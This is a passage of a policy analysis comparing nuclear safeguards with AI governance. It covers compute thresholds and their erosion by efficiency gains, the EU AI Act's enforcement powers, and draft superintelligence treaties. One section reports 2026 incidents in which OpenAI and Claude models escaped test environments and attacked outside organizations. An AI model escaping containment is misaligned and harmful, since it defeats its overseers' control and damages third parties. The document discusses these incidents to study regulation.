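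Inspectors also use quantities to sort the problems they find. Olli Heinonen, the former head of inspections, explains in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) that a discrepancy involving a significant quantity counts as a possible anomaly and goes to the director-general. The 2022 glossary refers more loosely to "a significant inventory difference". It also lists possible anomalies that involve no quantity, such as signs of tampering with the agency's equipment. In either case, the Board decides whether to act.

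The quantity therefore doesn't trigger a ruling, and past rulings have not corresponded to it. The Board found Romania in non-compliance over about one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity of plutonium. Iran held more than ten significant quantities of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but this did not in itself break the safeguards agreement, which requires states to declare nuclear material and does not limit how much they hold.

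### Compute thresholds in AI law

AI laws already contain similar thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both state laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

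Under these laws, a developer whose training run crosses the compute threshold takes on duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, but commits no offence. A European developer can also argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. Like the significant quantity, then, the compute thresholds identify what deserves attention. A treaty that penalised crossing the same threshold would rely on it much more heavily.

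Legislators chose compute because a company can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it afterwards. But compute is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

### How a compute line loses its meaning

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, a run of size *C* carried out *t* months from now will match a run today of size

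*C* × 2^(*t*/*h*).

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that *h* was about 8 months, using models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, two years from now a run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 8 × 10²⁴ today.

Most newer estimates show a faster fall. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which includes gains from training after a model's initial run, found a fall of about 3.5-fold a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got its high figure by weighting some ability levels more than others.

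The table applies these rates to the invented case of the undeclared run, in which 40,000 chips needed 60 days to reach about 10²⁶ operations. The last column shows how many of the same chips would be needed two years later to produce an equally capable model in 60 days.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time | Run today that matches 10²⁴ in two years | Chips needed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
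| 2.8 times | 8 months | 8 × 10²⁴ | 5,000 |
| 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 10²⁶ | 400 |
| 60 times | 2 months | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 11 |

A newer estimate, from October, is about 2.5 times a year. Tadepalli (2026) reached it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by pooling four estimates, three of which measure training compute. The fourth measures the compute needed to run a model, which his argument depends on. The February figure of 10 times is therefore the most recent one that fits a threshold on training compute alone.

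That figure is still uncertain. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI piece, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and reports a criticism that one of his own earlier estimates may be up to nine times too high. Drafters can't treat any row of the table as settled. But even at the slowest rate in the table, if negotiators take three years to agree on a threshold, it will be about 20 times too high by the time they sign it.

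How quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated may also depend on how large training runs are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large runs more than small ones: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a treaty that kept runs small would also keep its own threshold from becoming outdated as quickly. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, one hundred-millionth of a 10²⁶ threshold.

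*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two consequences of rising efficiency. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually developers could train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. In the extreme case, where a single consumer chip is enough, control through compute stops working. If efficiency rose 10 times a year, the second problem would arrive quickly, because the power use of 400 chips would hardly stand out, unlike that of 40,000.

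### Compute that the line leaves out

A company can also build a more capable model without a larger initial training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. California's law partly addresses this problem by counting such later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is harder to count. Epoch AI cites an early example that kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for 3 percent of its training compute. A treaty could add the large model's compute to the small one's total. But if a company distilled a model from another country, inspectors might never see the large model's training run, and the company could exceed the compute threshold without having done anything unusual.

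A threshold on training compute does not count the compute used to run a model. A model can often solve harder problems when given more time, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of reaching a given ability this way falls rapidly. Two identical, legal models could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how many chips their owners give them. An agency could set a second threshold for large-scale use, but it would flag many harmless businesses, because the same chips serve millions of ordinary customers.

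### Triggers based on ability

The alternative is to base the trigger on what a model can do. Such a trigger doesn't go out of date in the same way, since a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous however little compute it took to train. But a company can test most abilities only after it has trained the model, when somebody could already steal the weights.

The result also depends on which test the treaty names. On Epoch AI's general index of ability in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the index for software engineering, they scored 164 and 167. A trigger at 165 would catch only OpenAI's model on the first index and only Anthropic's on the second. Each company would prefer the index that puts its own model below the trigger, and perhaps a government that favours that company would too.

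Details that sound technical can shift by months the date when a model crosses a treaty's threshold. The research group METR measures how long a task a model can complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. According to figures Tadepalli cites, this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Suppose a treaty required success in 80 percent of attempts instead of half, and models could manage that only on tasks a fifth as long. The trigger would then come about ten months later, although no model had become safer.

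Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, and some train them for particular tests, but under a treaty with a trigger based on ability they would want low scores. Inspectors would have to decide how much time, money and skill to spend on getting the best performance out of a model, and a half-hearted attempt would let the model pass. A trigger based on ability therefore brings back much of the staff judgment that a fixed line was supposed to replace.

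Perplexity, the measure that Altman and Brockman suggested in November, avoids some of this because a company can track it during training. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and staff can't infer from that what the model could do after further training or with better tools. Perplexity would probably work best as an early warning that staff should begin proper tests.

### Who may move the line

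Someone has to update any compute threshold, and whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of progress, the fall in compute needed for a fixed ability and the rise in ability at a fixed level of compute. A threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute to reach, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at today's largest training run would be 25 times too low for the second purpose in two years. Governments that disagree about the purpose will disagree about where to set the threshold, even if they accept the same technical estimates.

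The nuclear figures have barely changed by comparison. The uranium figures date from the IAEA's first glossary in 1980. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections, so the figure is politically sensitive. An AI agency would face the same argument over money far more often.

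Governments could keep the power to change the threshold, as in California, where a state department reviews the law's definitions every year but only the legislature can change them. The EU instead lets the Commission adjust its threshold, and some draft AI treaties give the head of the agency a temporary power to do so. Staff can act faster than governments. But staff who can change a threshold by a factor of ten hold much of the discretion that the threshold was meant to remove, and they could use it to bring one company's next model under the rules.

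A schedule would leave less room for this. The treaty could lower the line by a set factor each year unless the council voted to stop it. If the schedule used a factor of 3 and the correct factor was 10, the line would be about 11 times too high after two years. That is bad, but much better than the 100 times it would be if the line had stayed fixed. Staff could propose corrections within a range that members had set beforehand, and no change would apply to a run that had already begun.

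### Whether consequences can be automatic

Even a perfect threshold doesn't settle whether crossing it should automatically bring a penalty. Two people who know the IAEA well disagree about this. Pierre Goldschmidt, who used to run its inspections department, wanted the Security Council to adopt standing resolutions that would apply to any state (*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, 2009). Under one, a state that the IAEA had found in non-compliance, and that then failed to cooperate fully, would have to suspend its enrichment and other sensitive nuclear work. Under another, which other experts had also recommended, a state that left the NPT after such a finding would have to surrender the nuclear material and equipment it had received under its safeguards agreement.

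A standing resolution is attractive because governments would choose the penalty before they knew who would suffer it. It would also reverse the effect of the veto. At present, one permanent member can block measures against a friendly state. Once the resolution existed, that member would have to get it repealed, and any of the other four could veto the repeal.

Goldschmidt also wanted the Board to treat any special report on a particular state as a report of non-compliance unless the director-general wrote that it was not one. In borderline cases, the staff would decide whether several small problems together justified a special report. The Board could still decline to make a formal finding.

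He anticipated the objection that staff would respond by hiding problems in their routine annual report. He thought this unlikely, because the agency would be discredited if a problem it had played down turned out to be a secret weapons programme. A report also need not lead to punishment, as when the Board sent Libya's case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". ElBaradei did report the facts about Iran in 2003, but his milder wording counts against the view that staff are unlikely to hide problems.

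Findlay concludes that the process "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic". No case has followed the simple path set out in the statute, and he expects any definition to fail in marginal cases, where the evidence is "suspicious but not damning". He wants the staff and the Board to keep their flexibility, including in how they respond, so that they can find unforeseen diplomatic or technical solutions.

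The two are closer on findings than on penalties. Goldschmidt's resolutions take effect only after the Board has ruled, so they leave room for judgment about ambiguous evidence. His test of whether a state "fully and proactively" cooperates is itself a standard that somebody would have to apply. Governments that wanted to protect a friend would shift their efforts to influencing how that standard is applied and how the Board votes.

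Goldschmidt is right that deciding penalties in advance makes favouritism harder. A standing resolution would also have made the Board's recent fifteen-month delay in reporting Iran to the Security Council much less important. But deciding in advance doesn't make a determined state obey. Iran went on enriching uranium after the Security Council ordered it to stop in 2006, so an automatic order might have achieved little more.

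For AI, an automatic consequence is most defensible when it is mild and easy to reverse, such as a duty to keep all records or admit inspectors. The uncertainty of compute estimates is by itself a reason not to make harsher consequences automatic. In the invented case, the engineers' estimate ranged from below 10²⁶ to above it, so a severe penalty at that threshold would have depended on a guess about how intensively the chips had been used.

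### Combining a line with judgment

The usual compromise is to open an inquiry when a training run crosses a fixed threshold, then let staff decide the outcome. Whether this helps depends on where the threshold is and whether staff can also act below it. The next table uses the same 100 training runs as before and assumes that the threshold's errors are independent of the staff's. The lower threshold in the fourth row catches all 10 dangerous runs but also 60 safe ones. The last column assumes that the council overturns a third of the staff's correct findings.

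| Arrangement | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs flagged | Loss | Loss with council interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line alone | 3 | 20 | 170 | 170 |
| Staff alone | 1 | 8 | 58 | 208 |
| Line starts inquiry, staff must confirm | 3.7 | 1.8 | 187 | 292 |
| Lower line starts inquiry, staff must confirm | 1 | 5.3 | 55 | 205 |
| Either line or staff can flag a run | 0.3 | 26.2 | 41 | 86 |

The compromise does worse than either the line or the staff alone if drafters reuse the original line. Staff never examine the 3 dangerous runs below it, and they wrongly clear some of those above it. A line that only starts an inquiry should therefore be much lower than one that carries a penalty. The lower line gives about the same result as having staff examine everything, with 30 fewer reviews. But it does not protect against the council, because every case still ends in a staff finding that governments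 can overturn.

Letting either the line or the staff flag a run protects best against interference, because runs above the line stay flagged even if the council rejects the staff's findings. But it flags 26 safe runs instead of 8. If each false alarm meant a loss of more than about 2 units, staff alone would do better when the council didn't interfere, and above about 8 units they would do better even when it did. This is another reason to attach only mild consequences to crossing the line. The independence assumption also makes this arrangement look better than it is, since a company that distils a small model in secret may escape both the line and the staff for the same reason.

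The IAEA's practice at the inquiry stage is close to this last arrangement. Inspectors check whether a significant quantity of nuclear material is missing, but they can also investigate something as small as a few particles of uranium or a locked door.

A deadline can also serve as a trigger. Goldschmidt argued that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria 30 days to open the suspected sites and provide documents, and asked for a special inspection if it did not. Staff would have used their judgment to decide what to ask for, but the date for escalating would have been fixed in advance. Everyone can agree on whether 30 days have passed, and a deadline doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. For an AI agency the period would have to be much shorter, perhaps 48 hours for network logs, with an extension if a government could show that an attack had made the deadline impossible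 to meet.

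## How the EU divides powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act combines a fixed compute threshold with staff judgment. Since August 2, 2026, EU officials have been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They can demand documents, test models and fine developers without a vote by member governments. This is the closest thing so far to a real test of a strong international AI staff, although it operates under conditions that a global agency would lack.

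### Officials, governments and scientists

The AI Office does the work of a secretariat. Under the act, it is a function of the European Commission rather than a separate agency, so the Commission formally makes its decisions. Officials and technical specialists do the daily work under the 27 commissioners, who are politicians nominated by the member states.

Each member state sends one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, renewable once, and one of the representatives chairs the meetings. The AI Office runs the Board's secretariat and attends without a vote. In cases about general-purpose models the Board only advises, although it resembles the council of an inspection agency.

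The third body is a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The European Commission picks the members for renewable two-year terms from people who answer a public call. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. During their term, members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

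Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the 60 members on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Its list includes eleven people from outside the European group, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, two Americans and a Chinese national. Miles Brundage, one of the Americans, used to work at OpenAI. The rules permit this because they cover only current ties. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair, but the Commission appoints the chair.

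The EU panel already exists when a case arises, so the Commission can't choose its members for their views on that case, whereas the WHO's director-general chooses an Emergency Committee after an outbreak has begun. The Commission does decide which panel members work on each task, after consulting the chair.

### One model from notification to fine

A company training a model in the invented case's 40,000-chip data centre would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a week if the chips averaged 40 percent of their peak rate. Under Article 52 of the act, a company that plans to offer such a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which most companies would know before they started training.

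The model then counts as posing systemic risk, which means roughly that it is capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The company can try to show that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. If it fails to persuade the Commission, it must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

A model below the threshold can come under the same duties if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after the panel issues a formal warning called a qualified alert. The Commission considers factors such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of users. The company can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if there are new reasons.

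If the Commission suspects a problem, it can request documents. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts for this, including panel members, and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the EU market. A company that breaks the rules or refuses one of these requests can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

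| Step | Who decides | Who has a say or learns of it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's rebuttal | Commission | Company submits its arguments | Courts can annul a rejection |
| Qualified alert | Panel, with 31 of 60 members in favour | AI Office receives it | AI Office can close it |
| Designation | Commission | Panel, if it has issued an alert | Courts |
| Request for information | Commission | AI Board learns of it | Courts |
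| Evaluation | AI Office | AI Board gives its view first | Courts |
| Required measures, up to a recall | Commission | AI Board learns of them | Courts |
| Fine | Commission | Company answers the preliminary findings | Courts, which can also change the amount |

No government, and no majority of governments on the AI Board, can block any of these steps. The Commission makes all six decisions between suspicion and sanction, including the choice of consequence, which governments make in the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies. It can also start an inquiry on its own initiative, which the OPCW's secretariat cannot.

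Judges are the main outside check on the Commission. A company has two months to challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, although the decision normally applies while the case is pending. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission has imposed.

Governments have less direct influence. They nominate the commissioners, and together with the European Parliament they approve the budget and can change the law. These powers resemble those any principal has over an agent, but they work too slowly for a government to protect a company from a particular decision.

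### How far the scientists can push

The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission then "may exercise" its powers after informing the AI Board, according to RGPD's *Article 90*. The act's preamble has stronger wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a preamble can't override an article, so the AI Office must look into an alert but doesn't have to act on it. IAEA lawyers have a similar dispute over "shall" and "may", though the EU's wording is clearer.

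An alert needs a simple majority of all the panel's members, not just of those who vote. If 30 members voted in favour and 15 against, the alert would fail by one vote. The panel's rules of procedure may allow votes by silence, in which members who don't reply count as agreeing. If that method applied to alerts, members who didn't reply would help an alert pass instead of helping to defeat it. The panel needs the agreement of its secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide, to adopt those rules.

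Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. It can ask the panel for more information, and the two weeks do not run until it has the answer. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a panel request for information, but not when it closes an alert. The regulation also does not require the Office to tell the AI Board about an alert it takes no action on, so governments might never learn that 31 experts had warned about a model. At the WHO, by contrast, the director-general must send every government the views of the experts he has overruled.

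The panel also depends on the AI Office for evidence. The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company if 20 of its 60 members support the request. Only a member whom the Commission's side has appointed as rapporteur, or lead author, for a task can submit the request, and the Office may refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. Any documents obtained go only to the rapporteur and two other members. If those three found something alarming, at least 28 other members would have to vote for an alert without having seen the documents.

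Members may begin preparing an alert whenever they like. But the regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they would apparently write any unrequested alert without pay.

Most of these limits have reasons. A leak of a company's technical documents could help thieves as well as competitors, and a majority requirement protects developers against a few members with strong views. But together the rules make the panel less useful when the AI Office is at fault than when the Office wants its help. Requiring the Office to explain each closed alert to the AI Board would take very little work and would make it much harder for the Office to dismiss an alert quietly.

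### Changing the threshold without a new law

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a measure that the EU's legislators have authorized it to adopt without a new law. It must first consult experts from every member state. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

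An objection needs 361 of the 720 members of Parliament, or 20 of the 27 governments if they represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Abstentions and absences therefore help the Commission. If 350 members of Parliament voted to object and 100 voted against, the new threshold would still take effect. In the Council, any eight governments can block an objection by not supporting it.

This is a reverse-majority rule, like the one for the EU's deficit fines, but its legal basis is firmer because the EU's founding treaties provide for delegated acts. The treaties allow such acts to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law. A developer caught by a lower threshold could argue that the threshold is essential because it decides who has duties, but this argument looks weak. The legislators expressly told the Commission to update the threshold, and meeting it creates only a presumption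 that companies can rebut.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power. The AI Act granted it for five years from August 2024, with automatic renewal unless one of them opposes it. Staff who made choices that governments disliked would therefore risk losing the power itself, as well as a vote on a particular decision.

The procedure is quick for an international rule but slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a threshold that was right when the Commission adopted it would be 1.8 times too high after three months of scrutiny and 3.2 times too high after six. The Commission can partly make up for this by designating a single model, which brings it under the rules without changing the threshold for everyone.

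### The first months of enforcement

The new powers came just after the first incidents that seemed to require them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about its incident.

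The Office had few staff for its work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. In late September, the *New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The panel of part-time outside experts has more members than either figure.

On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should get their models under control, and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. Its first known formal step was much milder, a request for information that it had sent to OpenAI and Anthropic by October 9, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe*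 (2026). The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting.

The panel issued no alert, but it held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping human control, and its members suggested questions for the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, any effects on the EU, and any changes they had since made to their risk assessment and security.

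A formal alert would have added little, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents and wanted to act. By early December, the panel does not appear to have issued any alert, and the Commission does not appear to have designated a model over its developer's objections. Nobody has therefore seen what happens when the panel wants action and the Office does not.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had sent its first request about ten weeks after receiving its powers, and two months later it had still not opened a formal case. That is slow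 for staff who need no government's permission. But both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, so a quick inspection to preserve evidence was less urgent than it would be if a developer were hiding a training run.

### Whether the act covers escapes during testing

The act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, asks whether the act covers models that escape at that stage. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

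Maarten Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the act required developers to report the OpenAI incident but may not require them to report future ones. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel, which suggests that members feel free to criticize the rules they help to enforce.

Even if the Commission's reading is right, a court will probably have to settle the question, since a company facing a large fine would have good reason to seek a ruling. The reading is in doubt because the EU regulates products that companies offer on its market. An AI treaty meant to control dangerous training would have to cover models from the start of training, including those that a company never plans to sell. Otherwise its inspectors, however strong their formal powers, could have no authority over the most capable models.

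### A stronger office and later deadlines

In July 2026, the EU's governments and Parliament amended the act through the digital omnibus, a law that widened the AI Office's powers over AI systems, the products that companies build from models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office gained new investigatory powers and exclusive authority over some systems that national regulators would otherwise oversee. These include certain systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

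The exceptions show where governments did not want to give up control. Governments were willing to let Commission staff supervise chatbots, but national authorities keep responsibility for AI in law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance, among other areas. The act excludes military and national security uses.

The same law postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Legislators gave the AI Office more authority while delaying some of the rules. They could delay those rules without challenging any decision by the staff.

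### Independent of whom?

Most of the criticism in 2026 was that enforcement was too weak. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that it was "not on the level" he wanted, and that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes so fast. The *New York Times* reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

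That hesitation came from the top of the institution that employs the staff. It could not have come from the AI Board, which has no veto. The commissioners who would answer for a fine on an American company also conduct the EU's trade negotiations with the US government. Politics can still affect individual cases when politicians head the secretariat, even if member governments have no say in those cases. Outsiders can't tell how much of the autumn's delay was due to this hesitation and how much to having only about 40 people.

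A separate agency with its own director would make it easier to see who had held up a case. It would also weaken the indirect accountability to voters that the present arrangement provides. Parliament can question commissioners in public and dismiss the whole Commission, but it has no such power over a panel of engineers. Christine Lagarde's objection to leaving a country's fate to experts would be weaker here, since the experts would be judging companies, but recalling a model that millions of people use at work is still a political act.

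The panel's independence is better protected than the Office's, though not completely. Its members may not take instructions from anyone, and the grounds for dismissal concern conflicts of interest, confidentiality and similar duties, so the Commission can't lawfully remove a member for supporting an unwelcome alert. But it could decline to renew the member's appointment after two years. A single longer term would remove that worry with little risk, because a few poor appointments would harm a panel of 60 less than a poor director-general would harm an agency.

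### What a global agency could take from this

The EU's division of powers depends on the accused being a company. Members of the AI Board don't judge each other, and the best-known developers under investigation are American, so no European government has had to watch the Commission penalize its national champion. A case against a French or German developer would be a harder test. When the Commission had to propose fines for Spain and Portugal in 2016, it recommended cancelling them. An AI agency whose findings accused the United States or China would be in a position much closer to the Commission's in the Spain and Portugal case.

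Companies can also take the Commission to court, which makes it easier for governments to tolerate powerful staff, because judges can correct mistakes without governments voting on each case. The United States and China are unlikely to accept judges with that much authority over their AI industries, and a large member can disable a court it dislikes, as happened with the WTO's Appellate Body. Without a court, governments would probably want the council to check the staff, which would bring back the political votes that the EU avoids.

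EU law also binds companies directly in all 27 member countries. A treaty normally binds states, so a global agency would have to ask a government to obtain a developer's logs or stop its training run, and that government might refuse. The treaty could require members to pass identical laws giving the agency's staff a right of entry, but a member could repeal its law. The EU also has power over most large developers because they want access to its market. A global agency would have no market of its own, so it would depend on members to withhold chips from developers or block their sales. Even an EU recall only removes a model from the European market, and its developer can still run it elsewhere.

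Several smaller parts of the EU system would be easier to adopt in a treaty. One is the presumption at the compute threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the party that has the records. Another is the Commission's power to designate a model without relying on the threshold. With a similar power, the staff in the invented case could have brought the model under the treaty's rules because of its abilities, whatever the exact number of operations. Accused governments would complain that this made the threshold meaningless, so a treaty might limit the consequences of designation to duties to report and admit inspectors, without penalties.

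A standing scientific panel with the right to raise an alarm would also suit a global agency, because it could help detect a director-general who was ignoring evidence. The panel should send its alerts to the council as well as the secretariat, so that the council would know about a warning even if the staff did nothing. It should also have a small budget that the secretariat doesn't control. It would be difficult to win agreement for the large majorities that the EU requires for an objection to a delegated act. They prevent any single government from stopping a new threshold, and the United States and China would each want that power.

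## What draft AI treaties give to staff and to councils

EU governments could stay out of individual cases partly because the Commission was judging companies. Under a treaty that limits what states may allow, any government might be accused, so its drafters must decide how far governments may judge one another. Two drafts from late 2025 differ greatly on this, although both would halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task.

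*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* came out in September 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It reuses much of the earlier draft's wording but would give the main decisions to the United States and China.

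Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the invented case of an undeclared run. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones are allowed without it. Scher and colleagues put the number of models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations at 50 to 100 as of mid-2025. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

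### Fifteen votes or two vetoes

In the September draft, all members meet in a conference with one vote each. The council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members that the conference elects, and nobody has a veto.

The November agreement has a council but no voting conference. The council begins with the United States and China and may add others later. It can act only if all its members agree, and any member can veto a decision by the staff, which the agreement calls the Coalition Technical Body.

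| Decision | September draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint or recall the head | Council, by two-thirds | Council, unanimously |
| Approve a challenge inspection | Council, by majority | Council, unanimously |
| Change a compute limit | Staff propose, council approves by majority | Staff, subject to either power's veto |
| Change a limit in an emergency | Head for 30 days, then council majority | Head for 30 days, then both powers |
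| Exempt a type of training | Council, by two-thirds, if the head thinks it safe | Staff, if the head thinks it safe, subject to veto |
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Staff | American and Chinese inspectors |
| Pause such a run | Staff | Staff, subject to veto |
| Rule on a breach | Council, by majority | Council, unanimously |
| Amend the treaty | All members, with none against | Both powers |

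The staff would have more freedom under the September draft than under the November draft in most of these decisions, but less over exemptions. Under the September draft, they would need approval from ten of the fifteen governments to exempt a large medical model, for example. Under the November draft, they could grant the exemption themselves, and it would stand unless the United States or China objected.

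The unanimity rule also protects the head of the staff in the November draft. The United States could not remove the head over a report that angered it unless China agreed. Under the September draft, ten governments could remove the head without giving a reason. But under the November draft, either power could refuse the head a second four-year term. Either could also stop funding the staff, which only the council's members pay for.

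Scher and colleagues defend the two-power council by arguing that no agreement can work without the two countries that lead in AI. They add that the rules can adapt faster when fewer governments have to agree to change them. They also expect each power to trust only its own verification, so the parties carry out inspections themselves, and the staff must share everything it learns with both powers.

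The paper presents its council as modeled on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and no vetoes. A closer precedent, which the paper also cites, is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance. The United States left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and no neutral body had ruled on the accusation.

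### Thirty days at a lower limit

Both drafts let the head of the staff change a compute limit immediately if delay would create a security risk. For example, if she learned of a training method that makes models near the limit dangerous, she could lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, halving the limit offsets about seven and a half months of that decline.

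She may have little time. A company with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak rate, would reach the old limit in 29 days. The data centre in the invented case, with 40,000 similar chips, would reach it in less than 18 hours. The September council must seek consensus for 24 hours before it votes, so the larger centre could reach the limit before the vote.

The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The September draft requires a majority of the members "present and voting", with at least ten present. If exactly ten attend and none abstain, six votes are enough, which is 40 percent of the council. Abstentions don't count as votes, so if four of the ten abstain, four votes are enough.

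Opponents can do better by staying away than by attending, because the council can't vote if six of its fifteen members are absent, and the limit then returns to 10²⁴. The five permanent members of the Security Council could do this with one other government.

Under the November agreement, the United States and China must both approve the lower limit. If China approves and the United States does not, the lower limit ends after 30 days. The company with 1,000 chips, which had to stop its run halfway, can then finish it in another 15 days. The head has only delayed the run, though a month may be long enough to test the unfinished model.

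It is unclear whether a veto could end an emergency change before thirty days have passed. The November text says that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that it could not. But the text also lets any council member veto the technical body's decisions, and the head's order is arguably one of them. The draft's notes say that the body's quick decisions must survive a veto by any council member, which favours the view that a veto could end the change early. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, says that the changes last "up to thirty days", which fits either reading.

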